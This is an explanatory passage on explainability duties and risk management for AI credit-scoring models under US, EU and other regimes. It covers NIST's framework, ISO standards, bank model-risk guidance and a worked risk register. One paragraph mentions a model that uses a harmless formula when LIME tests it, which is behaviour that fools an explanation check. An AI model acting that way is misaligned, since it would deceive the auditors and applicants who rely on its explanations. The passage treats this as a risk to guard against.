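ECOA also forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B long included an "effects test", under which a practice could be illegal even without intent to discriminate if it harmed a protected group and the lender couldn't justify it. If groups A and B in the fairness example were racial groups, approval rates of 80% and 57% could have led to a claim under this test.

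The CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) quotes the new text, which states that ECOA does not provide for the test. The same refusal letters from the lender would be equally lawful on 20 July and 22 July, but by the later date members of group B had lost a way to challenge the disparity.

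Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change. In the first, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, and the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community group filed the second in October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

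The EU has separate equality laws, which also cover indirect discrimination, such as a neutral rule that disadvantages one racial group. The GDPR restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as race or health, but it doesn't require lenders to compare approval rates across groups. That comparison requires data on who belongs to which group. Under strict conditions, the Omnibus allows more organisations to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

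### Two other approaches

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection law entitles people to a summary of their data and how an organisation processes it, but not to any information about a decision. A refused loan applicant could learn that the lender holds data on their income, debts and years in the job, but not why it refused them.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) finds that the Council of Europe's modernised Convention 108, a data protection treaty, has more generous wording on explanation than the GDPR. The convention would let people ask for the reasoning behind data processing whenever someone applies the results to them, even if a person, such as a loan officer, made the final decision.

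### The laws and NIST's four principles

The laws don't use NIST's vocabulary, but their duties match its principles roughly as follows.

| Duty | Explanation | Meaningfulness | Explanation accuracy | Knowledge limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Of the process | Yes | Yes | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Of the process and the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027) | To the lender | To the lender | Yes | The provider must state them |
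| AI Act, Article 86 (current effect disputed) | Of the system's role and the decision | Yes | Not explicit | No |
| ECOA notice | Of the refusal | Partly, since naming the factors is enough | Yes | No |
| FCRA notice | Of the credit score | Partly | Of the score, not the refusal | No |
| Bans on discrimination | No | No | No | No |

Article 86 doesn't explicitly require the explanation to match what the model computed, but a court would probably reject a false one. The biggest omission is that none of the duties in the table requires a system to stop when it reaches its knowledge limits, although Article 13 of the AI Act will make providers describe a system's limitations.

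The GDPR partly makes up for this by letting people ask for human intervention, but the retired applicant would have to know about that right and use it after the refusal. In the US, a letter giving length of employment and income as the reasons would probably satisfy Regulation B, even if the lender never mentioned that it had designed its formula for people in work.

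## How can explainability standards support AI risk management?

A lender has to look for failures like the retired applicant's rejection to catch them before they affect anyone, and this is the purpose of risk management.

Risk management is a cycle. An organisation decides how much risk it will accept, lists what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and how serious each failure is. It then drops the system, reduces the risk, passes the risk to someone else (such as an insurer), or accepts it. Afterwards it monitors the results and starts again, because models, applicants and laws all change.

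Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people a month and 2% of its letters give a false reason. Those letters mislead 20 people a month. If a check before posting catches 80% of them, 4 people a month still get a false reason, and the lender has to decide whether to accept that or pay for a better check.

### NIST's framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides this work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under govern, the lender would decide who is responsible for the loan scorer and how many false letters it will tolerate. Under map, it would work out who applies for loans and how a wrong refusal would harm them, and might notice that some applicants are retired. Under measure, it would test the system, and under manage, it would decide what to do about the results, including whether to stop using the formula.

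The framework is voluntary and covers every sector. "Explainable and interpretable" is one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also include safety, privacy and fairness.

NIST also publishes a playbook of suggested actions. Its section on the measure function, *Measure*, has separate entries for transparency, explanation and bias. For the loan scorer, the suggested actions would be roughly as follows.

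| Entry | What the lender would do | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8: transparency and accountability | Log decisions, test explanations on loan officers and applicants, count complaints and overrides | The application, score and letter for each refusal, and how long complaints took to answer |
| 2.9: explanation | Use a readable model if possible, and test explanations before releasing them | The formula, cut-off, data and intended use, with results for fidelity, consistency and robustness |
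| 2.11: fairness and bias | Compare groups, look for proxies, and decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable | Approval and error rates for groups A and B, and what the lender did if the gap was too large |

In 2.9, NIST partly agrees with Rudin, whose paper it cites. It recommends inherently explainable models "when possible or available", so a lender can still say that no such model was good enough. It also warns that explanations may not accurately summarise complex systems, and so need testing. NIST covers knowledge limits elsewhere in the framework, under the map function and safety.

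The playbook also lists questions for an organisation to answer in writing, including what level of explainability the system's purpose requires and how often to check that the system is still accurate, unbiased and explainable. The lender might answer that applicants need reasons they can act on, that loan officers need all three weights, and that it will check every quarter and after any change to the formula.

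But NIST leaves organisations to define their own acceptable limits. It also allows them not to measure a characteristic if they document and justify the decision. For example, a lender could follow the playbook without ever testing whether applicants understand its letters, as long as it recorded its reasons.

### A revision and a new name

NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics is about explanation, so the entries on transparency and explanation seem less likely to change than the entry on bias, which includes comparisons between demographic groups. This is a guess until NIST publishes the new version.

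Anyone looking for the new version should search for both "AI" and "super intelligence" (SI). An executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced the second term for what US agencies used to call AI, and NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page says the institute is updating its communications to match. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) now uses the new term, but the AI Risk Management Framework listed on it keeps its old title.

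The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, defines superintelligence (SI) as the technologies that the law already called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The new name therefore applies to existing systems, such as a bank's fraud detector, and doesn't mean that they are cleverer than people, as "superintelligence" usually does.

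### Explainability from start to finish

NIST organises the work by function, while ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, gives guidance on explainability for each stage of a system's life cycle. The stages come from ISO/IEC's general standard on AI terms. The loan scorer raises a different question at each stage.

| Stage | Question for the lender |
|---|---|
| Inception | Who will need explanations, and what will they do with them? |
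| Design and development | Will a readable formula do, or does the task need a neural network? |
| Verification and validation | Are the letters true, and do people understand them? |
| Deployment | Do loan officers know what the score leaves out? |
| Operation and monitoring | What do complaints and overrides reveal? |
| Continuous validation | If the model keeps learning, are last month's explanations still true? |
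| Re-evaluation | Do the people who apply now still match the people the lender designed it for? |
| Retirement | Can the lender still explain old refusals? |

Decisions in the early stages limit what the later ones can achieve. If the lender picks a neural network during design, its validators can test approximate explanations but can't make the network readable. The last stage is easy to forget, but an applicant may ask about a refusal months after the lender has replaced the model, and the lender can't rerun a model it has deleted.

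TS 6254 offers guidance, so an auditor has little in it to certify. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which it runs its AI, and an organisation can be certified for meeting them. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks and builds on ISO's general risk standard. A lender could use 42001 to make someone responsible for bad explanations, 23894 to assess how much harm they might do, and TS 6254 to choose better ones. The certificate would show that the lender has a process for managing its AI, but not that any particular letter is true.

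### A risk register for the loan scorer

Organisations usually record their risks in a register, with one row per risk. This register covers NIST's four principles. The thresholds are illustrative and don't come from any standard.

| Principle | Risk if it fails | Measure | Illustrative threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A refused applicant gets no reasons | Share of refusals sent with reasons | 100% | Head of lending | Send the missing reasons and fix the fault |
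| Meaningfulness | Applicants work on the wrong thing | Share of test readers who correctly predict whether a change would lead to approval | At least 80% | Head of customer service | Rewrite the letter and test it again |
| Explanation accuracy | A letter gives a reason that didn't affect the decision | False reasons in 300 randomly chosen letters, found by rerunning the model | None | Model validation team | Stop automatic letters and correct the false ones |
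| Knowledge limits | The formula scores people it wasn't designed for | Share of planted unsuitable applications that reach a loan officer | At least 99% | Product manager | Suspend automatic decisions until the check works |

A threshold is of little use without a sample size. If 1% of all letters were false, a random sample of 300 would contain no false letters about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. A sample of 30 would contain none 74% of the time, so a lender that checked only 30 letters could easily pass after sending hundreds of false ones.

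The reader test needs even more people. If 40 out of 50 readers predict correctly, the lender has hit 80%, but the true share could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. With 500 readers, the margin shrinks to about 3.5 points either way. The lender should also account for guessing, since readers who guess will get about half of yes-or-no questions right.

The lender has to meet all the thresholds at once. A letter that said only "We considered your finances" would contain no false reason, but nobody could predict anything from it. A lender could also pass the knowledge-limits test by sending every application to a loan officer, but the formula would then serve little purpose.

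### Risks that explanations create

A register should also cover the harm that good explanations can do. One risk is to trade secrets. Three counterfactuals for one applicant reveal the loan formula, so the lender might decide to give each applicant only one. That doesn't work if applicants compare letters. Suppose the original applicant learns that an income of 75 would have been enough. The retired applicant and the group B applicant with three years in the job each learn that they needed 55. If they guess that the lender adds up three weighted inputs and compares the total with 1, they can write

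75a + 0.4b + 2c = 1

55a + 0.2b + 0c = 1

55a + 0.3b + 3c = 1

The only solution is a = 0.04, b = −6 and c = 0.2, which is the lender's formula.

Applicants who know the formula can game it. Someone who needs a lower debt ratio could move a loan into a relative's name for a month, apply, and move it back. Their score would rise as much as if they had paid off the loan, but they would be no more likely to repay the lender. The lender can verify inputs and check whether people who qualify after a refusal repay as often as others with the same score. Keeping the reasons secret would stop some gaming but also stop honest applicants from improving.

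The lender may also have reasons to manipulate explanations, as with the model that uses a harmless formula when LIME tests it. NIST's playbook covers manipulation by the lender and by others. It suggests assessing how well explanations resist manipulation and protecting model development from people who would game them.

Explanations based on examples can leak private information. To justify refusing a loan, a lender might describe a similar borrower who defaulted, with an income of 48 thousand, a debt ratio of 0.42 and two years at the local quarry. A colleague might recognize that person. Reporting that 9 of the 20 most similar borrowers defaulted is safer, although a small enough group can still reveal someone's identity.

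People can also read too much into a true explanation. An applicant may treat the counterfactual about an income of 75 as a promise, but if the lender raises its cut-off from 1 to 1.2, they will need 80. Wachter and colleagues suggested that lenders commit to honouring the terms. A lender that doesn't want to do so should at least put an expiry date on the letter.

Finally, several experiments have found that an explanation can persuade a loan officer to accept bad advice. NIST suggests keeping statistics on overrides, but these are hard to interpret on their own. If overrides fall from 10% to 4% after the lender adds explanations, its officers may have learned when the model is right, or they may have stopped checking. The lender can tell which by planting some applications that the model gets wrong and seeing whether officers catch the errors.

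### What happened to the rules for banks

Banks are a good test of these ideas because they have had guidance on managing models for longer than most industries. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, best known as SR 11-7, which predates most explainable AI methods. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, whose paper the Bank for International Settlements published without endorsing its views, most such guidance around the world implies explainability without mentioning it. Under the 2011 guidance, for example, the staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when its outputs don't make sense, which is hard to do if nobody can explain how the model produces those outputs.

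The OCC was more explicit in a 2021 handbook for its examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the agency defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's decisions. It also expected a judgment on whether a model that was hard to evaluate was explainable enough for its use.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin, issued the same day, rescinded the handbook's booklet on models and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

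The new guidance mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as ways to check that a model is sound when studying its theory is impractical. A bank could therefore validate a neural network by showing that it predicts defaults as well as other models do, without explaining any of its decisions.

More helpfully, the agencies call for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. A validation team, not the model's developers, should therefore own the accuracy row in the register. The agencies also warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, which is close to NIST's principle of knowledge limits. Guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors, quoted by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, goes further and says that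 an AI system without enough confidence under new conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

The biggest limitation is that the agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Someone wrongly refused a mortgage may lose a home, while the bank loses some interest income and never finds out. A bank that thinks only about its own losses has little reason to worry about such mistakes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found the same gap in the older guidance they reviewed, none of which explicitly covered a firm's responsibility to customers affected by its models. NIST's framework also counts harm to individuals and communities.

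The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, generative AI and agentic AI, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. If the lender were a large national bank, whether the guidance applied would depend on which model it used.

| Version of the loan scorer | 2026 model-risk guidance |
|---|---|
| Formula with weights that a manager chose | Probably not covered, because it is simple arithmetic |
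| Neural network trained on past loans | Covered |
| Language model that reads the application | Not covered, because it is generative |

Leaving out the formula is reasonable, since anyone can check it. Leaving out the language model is harder to defend, because its explanations are the least reliable. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out such systems themselves. The agencies said they did so because the technology is new and changing fast, and the OCC promised a request for information about it. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, replies that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

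### When may a bank use a model it can't fully explain?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make the most developed proposal. They would require more explainability where mistakes have more serious consequences or where customers and regulators will want reasons, and make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Because every explanation method has flaws, they suggest banks may need several.

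They would also allow exceptions for models that fell somewhat short of the explainability standard but performed "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler ones. Suppose the loan formula misjudges 1,200 of 10,000 past borrowers. A bank could argue for using a network that misjudged 900, but not one that misjudged 1,180, because chance could easily produce a difference of 20.

In return, the bank would need to test repeatedly whether the model gives stable results, monitor its outputs, have people oversee it, and install a circuit breaker that automatically stops it in extreme conditions. Most of these safeguards protect against a bad model, not a bad explanation. They might be enough for a system that flags suspicious payments for staff to review, but not for loan refusals, because the lender still has to tell applicants why it refused them.

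Models from outside suppliers are a harder case. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must fully understand a third-party model before treating it as fit for purpose, which would exclude nearly every language model. The US agencies accept that a supplier may withhold its code and data. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and performance, but leave the bank to decide when it understands enough.

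Banks that work across borders also have to watch for differences in terminology. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how. NIST uses the two words the other way round. A bank asked for "explainability evidence" should check which meaning the regulator intends.

### The OCC's 2026 framework

The OCC partly filled the gap for generative AI on 4 November 2026. Its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners assess how banks use super intelligence, including in credit decisions. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to the models covered by the April guidance.

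Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's sixteen components, none of which is devoted to explanation. Explainability is one of nine factors that a bank could consider when it classifies the risk of a use, along with others such as whether a decision can be reversed. Under compliance, the OCC acknowledges that the complexity and opacity of super intelligence may make it harder to explain an outcome. The "Reporting & Transparency" component is mostly about reports inside the bank, although the OCC notes there that laws may require various notifications.

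This gives explainability a small role in risk management, because a bank that rates an unexplainable system as riskier could apply stronger controls to it. The OCC also says that a classification may depend on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced one that drafts memos. By that reasoning, even the readable loan formula deserves attention if a bank uses it to refuse thousands of people.

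But none of this defines a good explanation for banks. The OCC says its framework sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to the framework within weeks. The group said the framework doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It had already called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

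US law already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and the OCC says that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, so the demand for a guaranteed explanation is less radical than it sounds. Independent audits would add a further safeguard, because an auditor or examiner with clear instructions to rerun a sample of refusals could find letters giving false reasons that no applicant would think to question.

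Better Markets also complained, with some justification, that the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category and doesn't require banks to define a separate appetite for SI risk, but according to Morrison Foerster's summary, it also suggests that a bank's board may establish one.

Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that Michael Hsu, who used to run the OCC, wants banks and regulators to move from academic analysis to techniques focused on decisions when explaining language models. This makes sense for loans, where the lender can rerun the model on a changed application.

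### Do voluntary standards make a difference?

The obvious criticism of all these documents is that they are voluntary and let an organisation choose thresholds it already meets. If 60% of readers understand a lender's letters, the lender could set the threshold at 55% and report success.

One reasonable reply is that no single threshold would suit every system, because NIST wrote its framework for all sectors, including systems that hardly need explanations. Requiring a fixed score on one accuracy metric would also encourage developers to optimise for that metric, and different metrics rank explanations differently.

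Voluntary guidance can still have consequences. The US bank agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not following their model-risk guidance, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A lender can also make a voluntary standard binding on a software supplier by writing it into their contract.

The first reply is a good argument against one universal threshold, but not against narrower ones. A regulator could set a threshold for loan refusals alone, such as no false reasons in a random sample of a stated size. Regulators that don't want to choose a number could still specify the test and require lenders to publish the result. A lender that set its own threshold at 55% would then have to defend it in public, alongside competitors that scored 85%.

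The way NIST developed its framework doesn't show whether the standards reduce harm. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. This is good evidence that many experts found the framework sensible, but not that fewer people get false refusal letters because of it. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of harm reduction. American Banker cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, but hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so the number would have risen sharply under almost any rules.

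A bank with many branches could produce better evidence by introducing the risk register in half of them, chosen at random, and in the other half a year later. During that year, an independent team would rerun a sample of refusals from every branch, count the false reasons, and ask applicants what they thought they had to change. If the branches with the register did no better, the bank would conclude that the register had added paperwork without improving explanations.
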